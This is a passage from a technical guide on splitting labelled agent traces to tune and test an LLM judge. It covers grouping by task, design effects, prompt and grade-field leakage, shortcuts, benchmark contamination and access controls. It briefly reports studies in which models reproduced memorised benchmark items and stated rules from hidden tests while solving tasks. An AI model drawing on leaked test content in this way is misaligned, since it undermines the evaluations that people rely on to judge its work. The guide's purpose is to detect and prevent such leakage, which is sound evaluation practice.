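Little research has tested different ways of dividing the same labels. The closest study is *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* by Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), who combined the verdicts of seven judges into one prediction of the human label. Apart from a separate set of test labels, they used some labels to rank the judges, some to fit the formula that combined the verdicts, and some to choose among the fitted formulas. For moderate budgets, they recommend a ratio of 1:2:1 for these three uses.

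They then kept the total number of labels fixed, at 500 to 1,400 depending on the dataset, and compared that ratio with 1:1:1, 1:3:1 and 1:1:2. The mean squared error barely changed. It stayed between 0.186 and 0.188 on LLMBar, the dataset with the fewest labels, and varied by no more than 0.001 on the other three.

In a second check, Zhu and colleagues moved labels between ranking the judges and choosing among the formulas. On LLMBar, the error was 0.196 with fewer labels for choosing, 0.187 with the default split, and 0.184 with more. On the other datasets, the error changed by at most 0.002. This suggests that a team with few labels shouldn't take them from the set it uses to choose, unless it also compares fewer candidates. Zhu and colleagues advise considering fewer candidates when validation labels are scarce.

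The value of extra fitting labels also depended on the dataset. Increasing them from 20 to 300 cut the error on LLMBar from 0.221 to 0.183, but on RewardBench the error stayed at about 0.022 between 50 and 800 labels. A team can check this on its own data by tuning one judge on half its training traces and another on all of them, then comparing them on the development set. If they do about equally well, more training labels probably won't help much.

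These results apply only loosely to agent traces. The judges in the study compared pairs of answers or scored summaries, and fitting a formula to seven verdicts is much simpler than rewriting a prompt. On three of the four datasets, each comparison appears twice with the answers swapped, so the 500 labels on LLMBar cover only about 250 separate comparisons, which is still more than many teams have for one criterion.

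### An allocation for 100, 300 and 600 traces

Labelled traces should go to the test set first, because a team can't measure how good its judge is without one. A team that lacks a good development set may pick a slightly worse judge, but it can still measure that judge's performance. The table below assumes that 20% of traces fail and that whoever rewrites the prompt reads only the training traces. The last column also assumes a judge that catches roughly four in five failing traces.

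| Labelled traces | Training | Development | Test | Fails in the test set | 95% interval for TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | None | 70 | 14 | 52–92% (11 of 14 caught) |
| 300 | 90 | 90 | 120 | 24 | 64–93% (20 of 24 caught) |
| 600 | 200 | 160 | 240 | 48 | 70–91% (40 of 48 caught) |

With 100 traces, a three-way split leaves every part too small. A development set of 35 would contain about seven fails, so changing the verdict on one of them would move TNR by 14 points. The team should write one careful prompt using the 30 training traces, revise it only for clear mistakes, and then test the judge on the other 70. *VeRO* similarly split a task's 198 examples into 98 for tuning and 100 for testing, with no validation set, and acknowledged that choosing by training performance risked overfitting. If the team can find enough extra violations to make half of its 100 traces fails, the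 test set will have 35 fails, and catching 28 would give an interval of 64–90% for TNR. Cross-validation, which reuses the same labels in rotation, is another option.

With 300 traces, a development set becomes useful. Setting aside 120 for testing leaves 180, and splitting these equally between training and development follows the GEPA team's advice for fewer than 200 examples. Each of the two sets then has 18 fails, which in the development set is enough to reject a much worse prompt but not to separate two good ones. Since the shop has to keep all traces of a task in the same set, it would use 22 tasks (88 traces) for training, 23 (92 traces) for development and 30 (120 traces) for testing. A team that writes its prompt by hand and needs only a few worked examples could move some training traces into development.

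With 600 traces, the test set has nearly 50 fails, and doubling that number would narrow the TNR interval by only about six points, so more labels can go into tuning. The GEPA team's 80/20 ratio would split the remaining 360 traces into 288 for training and 72 for development, leaving about 14 fails in the development set for choosing between versions of the judge. Using 200 for training and 160 for development raises that to 32 fails, and still leaves more training traces than the 24, 59 and 150 examples in the three studies with large test sets described above.

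If only 5% of traces fail, the same three test sets would contain about 4, 6 and 12 failing traces. Changing the split ratio wouldn't help much, so the team should use its next labels to find more failing traces.

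## Keeping related traces on the same side of the split

The shop's 300 traces come from 75 tasks, with four runs of each. If a script randomly splits the individual traces into 90 for training, 90 for development and 120 for testing, about two-thirds of the test traces will share a task with a training trace, and about 94% will share one with a training or development trace.

With a random split, the judge can pass the test by recognising the task, because runs of one task share the customer, the order, the rules that apply and often the agent's mistake. Suppose a customer wants a refund on a coffee machine bought 45 days ago, and the agent wrongly grants it in all four runs. One run lands in the training set, and someone adds a rule to the prompt to fail any trace that refunds a coffee machine. The judge then gets the other three runs right without checking the purchase date. But that rule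 misses a late refund on a kettle and wrongly fails a refund on a coffee machine bought ten days ago.

### How much the task gives away

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tests predictors that use no information from the run they are scoring. It reports AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The data from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, averaged four runs per task and model. One predictor scored each run by how often the other runs of that task and model failed. Its median AUROC was 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent settings. A similar predictor reached 0.945 on about 80,000 coding runs. Neither can distinguish a successful run of a task from a failed run of the same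 task, but such pairs make up less than 1% of the pairs that AUROC compares.

The agent in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded every time on 77 of them and failed every time on 28, so for 70% of the tasks, any one run's outcome matched the other seven. These figures measure task completion, and compliance with a single policy could vary more between runs. The shop can check by counting how many of its 75 tasks have the same label on all four runs.

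Leakage has long been a leading cause of errors in applied machine learning, according to *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, measured the effect of one kind of leakage by splitting the same agent traces both at random and by task. A simple statistical model predicted whether each run failed, first from counts of things such as steps and tool calls, then with extra features describing which earlier steps each step relied on. The table shows how much the extra features raised AUROC.

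| Traces | Random split | Split by task |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (600 runs of 35 coding tasks) | +0.085 | −0.011 |
| tau-bench (660 customer-service runs, with repeated tasks) | +0.046 | +0.028 |
| OpenHands (600 runs of 574 coding tasks) | −0.004 | 0.000 |

On SWE-agent, the improvement disappeared when the model had to predict failures on new tasks. A team that saw only the random split would have reported a clear improvement. The grouped figure is rough, though, because only five of the 35 SWE-agent tasks had any successful run. The split hardly mattered on OpenHands, where few tasks had more than one run.

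Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on LLM judges in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers, then tested them on new answers to the training questions and on answers to new questions. Nearly all the judges did worse on the new questions. The gap could be smaller for a judge whose prompt is revised, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and these judges were trained on at least 10,000 examples, which gave them more opportunity to memorise.

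Splitting by task can't remove a clue that appears in every task. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) fine-tuned judges to find the faulty step in a trace, and the judges scored 99.7–100% on unseen tasks. In nearly every trace in the dataset, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points.

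### What ties traces together

| Tie | What the traces share | Key to record |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The request, the facts and often the mistake | Task identifier without the run number |
| User or account | Order history, wording, repeated complaints | Account number, scrambled for privacy |
| Scenario template | Everything except names, dates and amounts | Template identifier |
| Code repository | Files, tests and conventions | Original repository, including for copies of it |
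| Resumed or forked session | The opening messages, sometimes most of the trace | Identifier of the first session |
| Near-duplicate text | Wording, with no identifier in common | None, so the team has to search |

Identifiers often already contain the key needed to group related traces. Mabrouk split the airline traces by task, and *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* grouped questions by the source article named in each identifier. Identifiers are worth checking even in a finished split. *Dream2Discern* (2026) compared the part of each identifier that names the source task and found 19 source tasks on both sides of a split, covering 26 of the 332 test traces.

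Some ties between traces matter more than others. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues held out whole tasks and predicted failure from each task's text and repository, AUROC was about 0.60 on one set of coding runs and 0.62 on another. These predictions were better than chance, but much weaker than predictions based on how other runs of the same task turned out.

A team should keep traces that share a feature together if the traces it wants to grade later won't share that feature with them. New customers will have different accounts, so the shop should keep each account's traces together. The refund policy will be the same for everyone, and grouping traces by it would only put all 300 in one group.

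### Building the groups and assigning them

Traces can be related indirectly. If traces A and B come from one task, and B and C from one account, all three have to stay together even though A and C have no key in common. If each trace is drawn as a point, with a line between any two that share a key, then all the points that can be reached from one another along the lines form one group, called a connected component.

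1. Record the keys for every trace. Treat a blank field as no key, or all the traces with a blank account number will end up in one group.
2. Join traces that share any key and find the connected components.
3. Assign whole groups to the training, development and test sets, starting with the largest, because small groups are easier to fit in at the end.
4. Search for near-duplicates in different sets. If there are any, join their groups and repeat the assignment.
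5. Check that no key appears in more than one set, then save the list before anyone runs a judge.

```
for each trace:
    for each kind of tie:
        if the trace has a key of that kind:
            join it to the other traces with that key
groups = connected components

repeat:
    empty the training, development and test sets
    for each group, largest first, equal sizes in random order:
        add it to the set where it brings the numbers of
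        passes and fails closest to their targets
    find similar traces in different sets
    join the groups of every confirmed pair
until there are no confirmed pairs
```

The shop can measure how far a set is from its targets by squaring the gap between each count and its target, then dividing by the target. It wants 96 passes and 24 fails in its test set. A shortfall of two fails gives 4/24, or 0.17, while a shortfall of two passes gives only 0.04, so the measure gives more weight to the rarer class. Zhao used StratifiedGroupKFold, a function in the Python library scikit-learn that keeps groups whole and balances labels across equal parts. The shop could use it to make ten parts, with three for training, three for development and four for testing. It can try several random orders and keep the best balanced split, but it mustn't choose the split on which a judge scores best.

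To find near-duplicates, the shop first removes the system prompt, policy and tool descriptions, which appear in every trace. It then replaces names, dates and order numbers with placeholders and breaks the remaining text into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity of two traces is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one trace has 400 distinct sequences, another has 500 and they share 300, their similarity is 300 / 600 = 0.5.

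No single similarity cut-off suits every collection. Someone who won't be editing the judge's prompt can read the pairs in order, starting with the most similar, and stop when the two traces in a pair share only a general subject. A program can quickly compare all 21,600 pairs of a test trace and a training or development trace. It should also compare the customers' opening messages separately, because long tool results can hide a repeated request. Comparing word sequences misses paraphrases, but the shop can find those with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

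### How many independent traces the test set is worth

Grouping prevents this leak, but four runs of one task still don't provide four independent pieces of evidence. A judge that misunderstands the task may get all four wrong. Let $r$ be the correlation between the judge's correctness on two traces from the same group. If $v$ is the variance for one trace, the average over a group of $m$ traces has variance:

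$$\frac{mv + m(m-1)rv}{m^2} = \frac{v}{m}\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

The numerator adds the variances of the $m$ traces to the covariances of their $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of traces by it gives the effective sample size. The shop's 120 test traces come from 30 tasks with four runs each. If $r$ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 120 traces carry as much information as 120 / 2.5 = 48 independent traces.

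| Correlation within a task | Design effect | What 120 traces are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 92 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 48 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 30 |

This is a strong reason to label more tasks instead of more runs. If $r$ = 0.5 and the shop labels four more runs of each of the 30 tasks, the effective sample grows from 48 to 53. Using the same 120 labels on 30 new tasks would bring it to 96. The runs of a single task can never count as more than $1/r$ independent traces, however many there are. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of the same item, so ten ratings counted as fewer than two independent ones.

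Measured correlations within groups vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and models' correctness on questions about the same rule correlated at 0.87 to 0.91. The design effect was about 40, which widened a margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), with ten runs on each of 36 facts, the correlation was only 0.077, but the design effect was still 1.69. Even weak correlations matter when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal one. Grouping makes practically no difference when almost no judgments share a prompt, as in the chatbot comparisons in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026).

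The shop therefore has to estimate $r$ from its own judge's errors. Let $p$ be the share of traces the judge gets wrong and $q$ the share of same-task pairs in which it gets both wrong. If errors were independent, $q$ would be about $p^2$, so:

$$r \approx \frac{q-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The final judge got 10 of the 120 test traces wrong. Suppose it was wrong on all four runs of one task, two runs each of two other tasks, and one run each of two more. Each task's four runs make six pairs, so the 30 tasks have 180 pairs, and both verdicts are wrong in 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 of them. Then $p$ = 10/120 = 0.083 and $q$ = 8/180 = 0.044, so $r$ is about 0.49. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) estimates the same kind of correlation for agents' scores by analysis of variance, which compares differences between tasks with differences between runs of the same task. The standard version of that analysis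 gives 0.50 for the shop's test traces.

The judge made so few errors that a single task can change this estimate substantially. If the judge had been right on all four runs of the worst task, $r$ would be about 0.18 and the test set would be equivalent to 78 independent traces instead of 48. The shop should therefore calculate its intervals for several values of $r$. It should estimate $r$ from the judge's errors rather than from the agents' successes and failures, because the two can cluster differently. In one of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, about 70% of the variance in success lay between pairings of task and model, but a judge's mistakes could cluster much less.

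TNR needs its own calculation. If the shop's 24 test fails come from eight tasks, with three in each, and $r$ = 0.5, they carry as much information as 12 independent fails. The 95% interval for a judge that catches 20 of the 24 then widens from 64–93% to 55–95%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in simulations that accurate intervals for grouped texts also need an adjustment for the small number of groups. A common adjustment takes the multiplier from a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. With eight groups, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.36 and the interval widens to 49–96%.

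When the shop compares two versions of a judge, $r$ should describe the differences between their results on each trace. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does this for paired runs of editing tasks.

### When one group is very large

For groups of unequal size, $m$ in the design effect becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of traces. One large group can then greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a test set has 60 traces from separate tasks and another 60 from a single group. Then $m$ is 30.5, and with $r$ = 0.5 the design effect is 15.75. A simple average of all 120 traces is less precise than an average of eight independent ones, although the 60 separate traces alone would give the precision of 60.

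The shop should first find out why the group is so large. Staff may have run many unrelated tests from one account. If so, the account key is misleading, and the shop can ignore it for those traces. Sometimes one or two traces connect two otherwise separate groups, and discarding those traces does less harm than keeping both groups together.

If the traces in a large group really are related, the whole group can go into the training set. The test set keeps its many small groups, but the score no longer covers the kind of trace in the large one. Alternatively, a few traces from the group can be kept and the rest discarded. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* took at most three failed runs from each task. If the kept traces are in the test set, the discarded ones must not go into training.

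Occasionally a team has to make a narrower claim. Zhao wanted to split the SWE-Gym collection by repository, but only two of its 11 repositories contained a failed run, so most test sets would have had no failures. A team in that position can split by task and claim only that its judge works on new tasks in known repositories.

### What each split allows a team to claim

The right split depends on what the judge will grade.

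| Traces in the test set | What a good score supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of tasks used for tuning | The judge can grade this fixed set of tasks | No evidence about other tasks |
| New tasks | The judge can grade similar requests from new customers | Future requests may be different |
| Traces from a later period | The judge still works some time after tuning | Several things may have changed at once |
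| Runs of an unseen agent model | The judge can grade that model | The next model may behave differently |

Testing on known tasks is reasonable if the shop only wants to compare releases of its agent on the same 75 tasks. It is then fine for the judge to learn details of those tasks, and Singh and colleagues found that judges usually did better on questions they had seen in training. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which predicts agent failures, deliberately uses a split in which every held-out task also occurs in training. The score is misleading if someone presents it as evidence about new tasks. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of hijacked agents, avoids this by stating that its split measures performance on new traces but not on new tasks, since every task template occurs in all three sets.

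If the judge will grade traces from live customers, a test on new tasks is closer to its actual use. The judge will usually score lower on this test, and there must be enough separate tasks to fill each set. The test also mixes old and recent traces, so it can't show whether the judge will grade accurately when the products change next month or the agent is updated.

Splitting by date matches how a team uses a judge, tuning it on past traces and then grading later ones. It can reveal problems caused by new policies, new customers or a new agent. But if accuracy falls, the date alone doesn't show which change caused it, and a quiet fortnight may contain very few fails. A date split also keeps the most recent traces out of tuning, although they probably resemble future traces best. Related traces can still leak across the split, because customers return and templates recur. To claim that the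 judge works on new tasks in a later period, the shop has to drop test traces whose group also appears before the cut-off.

The results on new models are a reason to test the judge on traces from the latest agent. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models, and in every setting they tested, the judges were less accurate on answers from stronger, newer ones. Because the newer answers might be harder to grade, Singh and colleagues also trained judges on those answers and compared both kinds of judge on the same test. Training on newer answers helped every time, by up to 7.6 points on maths questions, though some gains were very small.

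If two of the shop's four runs per task came from an older model and two from a newer one, it could separate the effect of a new task from that of a new model:

| | 45 tuning tasks | 30 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90 traces for tuning | 60 traces to test new tasks |
| Newer model | 90 traces to test the new model | 60 traces to test both changes together |

This would leave 90 traces for tuning instead of 180, and each set of 60 would have about 12 fails, too few to detect anything but a large difference. With 300 labels, the shop would do better to include both models in tuning, split by task, and report the test results separately for each model. It can then label a small batch of traces from new customers whenever it changes the agent's model or the refund policy.

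## Leaks that remain after a clean split

The shop has divided its 75 tasks into three sets, and no task, customer or near-duplicate appears in more than one. Information can still leak from the test set into the judge's prompt, and a trace can contain clues to its own label. The judge can use these clues equally well in all three sets, so the test score rises along with the others and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

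### Test traces and test errors in the prompt

Test labels leak most directly through the worked examples in the judge's prompt. With some judges, a program looks up the most similar labelled traces for each new trace and adds them to the prompt with their verdicts. If someone built the lookup index from all 300 traces before the split, the closest match to a test trace is the test trace itself, and the judge only has to copy the label.

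Prompt examples can leak information about a test task even when each trace is excluded from its own examples. Potato's *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, the documentation of an annotation tool, describes an automatic step that adds cases where a human corrected the judge to the prompt as examples, then measures kappa again on the same labelled pool. The tool leaves out a trace's own correction when the judge grades it, but on the shop's data, corrections from the other three runs of that task could still appear. In the documentation's sample output, kappa rises from 0.42 to 0.71, but such a result doesn't show how much of the rise would carry over to new tasks. The shop should build its index from training traces only. It should also save the full prompt behind every test verdict, so a script can check that each example has a training identifier.

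Test errors can also reach the prompt through a person. For example, someone reads through the test mistakes, notices that three involve vouchers, and adds a sentence about vouchers to the rubric. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured an automated version of this. They had a model rewrite a prompt for deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay, and tested the prompt on 64 items. The original prompt got 44 right. After two rounds of rewriting based on 30 training items, it got 47. When they gave the model the test items as feedback, the rewritten prompt got 61.

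That was a single run on one task, and an optimiser that reads every test item with its answer learns more than a person skimming a few mistakes. A person's edits would probably inflate the score less, but the inflation couldn't be detected from the score alone. The simplest protection is a scoring script that returns only the four counts of the confusion matrix. Once someone has read the test errors and edited the prompt, the test traces become development traces, and the shop needs new ones for testing.

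Optimisers also copy details from training traces into the prompt. According to GEPA's FAQ, early prompts tend to contain a lot of information from the first examples, sometimes including specific content, and later rounds turn it into general rules. A short run may end before that happens. If the split is clean, the copied details don't inflate the test score. They are a form of overfitting, like the earlier rule about coffee machines, and usually show up as a training score well above the development score. They become a leak if the team missed a near-duplicate between the training and test sets and the copied detail also fits the test trace.

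GEPA's FAQ suggests adding a constraint such as "avoid including specific values from feedback", and Mitra and Mahmud told their optimiser not to reuse the scenario of any example. But a ban on specific values could also remove the 30-day limit, which the judge needs. The shop should keep the refund policy in a fixed part of the prompt that the optimiser can't edit.

### Answers stored inside the trace

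Software that grades an agent's run often saves the grade in the same file as the messages. The grade could be a reward of 0 or 1, a list of the checks that passed, or an error banner that the interface added after grading. If the team pastes the whole file into the judge's prompt, the judge can just read the grade. Less obvious clues include a file name such as "refund_fail_017", a labeller's comment, and a later note that a supervisor reversed the refund.

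An almost perfect score from the first draft of a judge is a reason to look for such a field, which the judge's written reasoning may even mention. Deleting the field and rerunning the judge on development traces shows how much the judge's accuracy depended on it. Splitting the traces doesn't prevent this leak, because the field is in every set, just as the reasoning that stopped at the faulty step was in nearly every trace that Xu and Gao examined.

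Listing the fields the judge may see is safer than listing the fields to remove, because the next version of the trace software may add a field that the removal list doesn't cover. A field can be allowed if it will exist when the judge grades a production trace. Results from tests the coding agent ran during its work are legitimate evidence, but results from tests the grader ran afterwards give the judge the answer it is supposed to predict. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave judges of coding agents only the repository's name, the issue to fix and the agent's patch, and kept the test outcomes as reference labels.

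The task text can also contain the answer. SWE-bench is a public collection of real software issues for agents to fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual screening in which 32.67% of successful patches had their solution in the issue text or comments. A judge can check such a patch against that solution, but it can't do this for a production issue that comes without one.

### Shortcuts that predict the label

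Suppose the shop's older agent model produced 150 of the traces, 45 of them fails, and the newer model produced the other 150, with 15 fails. A judge that fails every trace from the older model and passes every trace from the newer one catches 45 of the 60 fails, for a TNR of 0.75, and passes 135 of the 240 good traces, for a TPR of 0.56. These add up to 1.31, compared with about 1 for random guessing. Yet the judge gives every trace from the same model the same verdict, so it doesn't separate passes from fails within either model. The test set won't reveal this because it also contains traces from both models. The judge's advantage over guessing disappears once the shop retires the older model.

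Length can work in the same way, because an agent in trouble often retries and leaves a longer trace. *BabelJudge* (2026) also describes a bias in judges towards longer traces, whether or not the extra steps add anything. Potato checks for this bias by comparing the length gap between passing and failing outputs under the judge's verdicts with the gap under the humans' verdicts.

To check the data for shortcuts, the shop can train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on only the metadata of the training traces: the agent model, the date, and the numbers of steps, tool calls and words. It then calculates the classifier's AUROC on the development traces. With about 18 fails and 74 passes, a useless classifier would usually score between 0.35 and 0.65, even if all the traces were independent, so only a high AUROC is informative. A high AUROC shows that a shortcut is available, but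 not that the judge uses it.

The next step is to calculate TPR and TNR separately for each agent model, and for short and long traces. The shop can then edit some training or development traces and see what happens to the verdicts:

| Edit | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|
| Swap the agent model's name for the other one | Stay the same |
| Replace names, products and order numbers throughout the trace | Stay the same |
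| Add harmless steps, such as a repeated order lookup | Stay the same |
| In a compliant trace, change the purchase date from 10 to 45 days before the refund | Change to fail |
| In a trace that fails only for a refund after 45 days, raise the policy's limit to 60 days | Change to pass |

Sun and colleagues reran a judge on the same input and saw 6–9% of its verdicts flip, so the shop should also rerun the unedited traces and compare their flip rate with that of the edited traces. If renaming the customer flips 8% of verdicts, that is probably noise, but 25% would mean that the judge relies on names or on something else the renaming changed.

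The edits that should produce a fail also need a comparison with the original traces. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, and a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of the runs with those faults. It flagged the clean runs at the same rate, and it couldn't have detected the faults because its input was identical with and without them. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs. Subtracting the flag rate on the originals from the flag rate on the edited copies gives a fairer measure than recall alone.

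A judge can be more accurate for some agents than for others even when the agent's name is hidden. Li analysed three judges' verdicts on patches from 35 coding agents, each tested on the same 250 issues. The prompt didn't name the agent, but the judges' errors still depended on which agent wrote the patch, even after Li matched patches by issue and outcome. The judges accepted more failed patches from the more capable agents, perhaps because those patches looked more convincing.

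Li also ran a randomised experiment on whether being shown the agent's final message makes judges accept more failed patches, and found no effect. This is some evidence against the idea that judges are lenient because they rely on the agent's account. But these judges were also given the patch, and a judge grading a long customer-service trace might rely on the account more.

### What the judge model saw before tuning

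When a team tests its judge on a public benchmark, the tasks and solutions may already be in the judge model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens, including scraped code repositories, blog posts that explain solutions, and question-and-answer collections used for later training. A judge that has memorized a solution can compare the agent's work with it, which it couldn't do on the shop's live traces.

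Recent evidence that models memorise benchmarks is strong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It gave each model several solved examples and a test question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. The paper counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete question and reference answer without having been given either. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, which contains short programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, which contains science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

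The same researchers looked for memorised grading rules in agents. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that seemed to come from the hidden tests while it was solving the task, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for its predecessor. These figures are approximate because an automatic judge did the counting. The models were solving tasks rather than judging them, but a judge built on such a model could fail an agent for breaking a rule that the agent never received.

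Fewer studies test judges directly, and their results are less alarming. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) gave judge models the first 150 words of student essays from two public collections, asked them to continue, and compared the continuations with the real essays, using synthetic essays as a control. None of the 22 combinations of judge and collection showed signs of memorisation. The test would miss a model that had memorised an essay's score but couldn't reproduce the essay.

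*Skywork-Reward* (2024) trained models to score answers, then found that the training data overlapped with RewardBench, a public test for such models. The training data shared a sequence of more than seven words with 673 of the test's prompts, and still did with 460 after cleaning. Models retrained on the cleaned data scored higher, so overlap doesn't always inflate a score. Some of the matches may also have been common phrases. The paper didn't measure how much contamination changes a judge's accuracy on agent traces.

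Contamination could also make an agent and its judge agree for the wrong reason. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that models may agree because they saw the same benchmark items in training. If both have memorized the same flawed public solution, the judge may mark it correct. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related bias that arises when related models generate the data and judge the results.

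Private production traces avoid most of this. The shop's labels have never been public, and a trace recorded after the judge model's training ended can't have been part of that training. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that even restricted benchmarks can enter training indirectly, for example when one model learns from another's output. The shop should check whether its model provider may train on the traces it sends, and prefer test traces that are newer than the judge model. If it took its 75 tasks from a public benchmark, the tasks and solutions would still be public even though the traces are private.

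A team that has to use public tasks can change a requirement, work out the new correct verdict, and check whether the judge reaches it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 familiar coding tasks but only 68.0% of modified versions. Some of that drop could have come from the modified versions being harder, so a team using this method should first have people confirm that the modified traces are no harder to judge.

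### Searching the prompt and shuffling the labels

An overlap search can find test content that was copied into the prompt. Someone who doesn't edit the prompt should run the search, because it requires access to the test traces. Mitra and Mahmud put the final prompt into lower case, removed the punctuation and searched the data for every eight-word sequence in the prompt. The only matches were stock phrases. The shop should first delete the refund policy and tool descriptions from both the prompt and the traces, or every trace will match.

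Common phrases can still cause false alarms. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counted non-identical prompts as overlapping only if they also shared something specific, such as a name or a quoted title. This rule removed just 27 of 12,999 training prompts. The shop could look for shared order numbers, customer names and unusual products.

This kind of search misses paraphrases. *CoreEval* (2025) cites earlier work showing that rephrased test items could escape string matching and let a fairly small model score about as well as GPT-4. The shop can use embeddings to compare each rule in the prompt with the customers' opening messages and the labellers' written reasons, then read the closest pairs. The development traces provide a baseline for the test traces. The prompt shouldn't contain content from either set, so its rules should be about equally close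 to both. If they are clearly closer to the test traces, someone should find out where those rules came from.

A second check runs the whole tuning process on labels that carry no information:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training and development traces, but leave the test labels alone.
2. Remove the labellers' written reasons, which would give away the true labels.
3. Repeat the tuning from the same starting prompt, including any lookup index, optimiser and choice of threshold.
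4. Compare the tuned judge with the starting judge on the test set, using the sum of TPR and TNR.

A judge tuned on shuffled labels should do no better than the starting one. Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because an optimiser can still learn from shuffled labels that most traces pass. If 80% of traces pass, a judge that passes everything is 80% accurate without any leak.

A clear gain suggests that test labels enter the process somewhere, perhaps through the index. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar warning sign, where benchmark scores improve after a model is trained on random rewards. A gain isn't proof, because an optimiser may add sensible general advice that would help with any labels. Several shuffles are more reliable than one, since the test set has only 24 fails. The shop should run this check after recording its real final score,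 so that the results can't influence the choice of judge. The check won't detect a grade field or a revealing model name, because the starting judge can read those too.

### Access rules for a small team

In a team of three, one person who doesn't edit the prompt can have sole access to the test traces, their labels and the written reasons. The files should be in a separate store outside the project's shared folder. The other two hand over a finished judge and get back four counts. If nobody can take that role, an automated job with its own password can do it instead.

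Coding assistants and prompt optimisers may read any file they can reach, so they shouldn't have access to the store either. Tools with web access need more care if the test data is public. For *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), researchers blocked web addresses that exposed the test labels, then had a model audit all 60 runs in case they had missed any. Blocking lookups doesn't stop a model from using memorised answers, which *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) lists as a remaining limitation of its locked-down tests.

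The team should log every test run, including practice runs and crashed runs, with the date, the reason, the judge version, the result and who saw it. Li's log of changes to the study plan is a good model because each entry states which results were already known. A reader can see, for instance, which analyses Li added after the customer-service results were known but before reading any coding verdicts.

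Before anyone opens the test set, the team should also record a hash of the final judge, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the underlying files changes. The hash should cover everything that affects the verdict: the prompt, examples, lookup index, model version, sampling settings, threshold and the code that reads the judge's answer. Li recorded hashes with the study plan before requesting any of the main verdicts, and tried out prompts on 40 separate issues. Li acknowledges that a private repository's history is weaker evidence than an independent timestamp. Emailing the hash to someone outside the team is an easy improvement. The team should also turn off automatic formatting for these files, because it can change their bytes, as it did in Li's project.

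The hash can't show that nobody read the test traces beforehand, so the team also needs the separate store and the log. It also can't prevent changes to a model that runs on a provider's servers. In Sunkavalli's study, a provider withdrew one of the 12 judge models partway through, and all five changes of model version shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Sunkavalli had each judge rescore 12 fixed essays at intervals to detect such changes. The shop could do the same with a few dozen training traces, once when it records the hash and again just before the test. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a set that small will reveal only a large change.

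## Overfitting through repeated choice of prompts

Suppose the shop has eliminated all data leakage. It writes 20 versions of its judge prompt, runs each on the development set and keeps the one with the highest score. That score will usually be higher than the prompt would get on new traces, because part of its lead is luck with these particular traces. The size of that part depends on the number of versions, the number of traces and how similar the versions are.

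### How much luck the winner has

The effect is easiest to calculate when all versions are equally good. Suppose each has a true accuracy of 80% and the development set has 120 independent traces, 24 of which are labelled as fails. A version's measured accuracy then varies around 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 120), or 3.65 percentage points.

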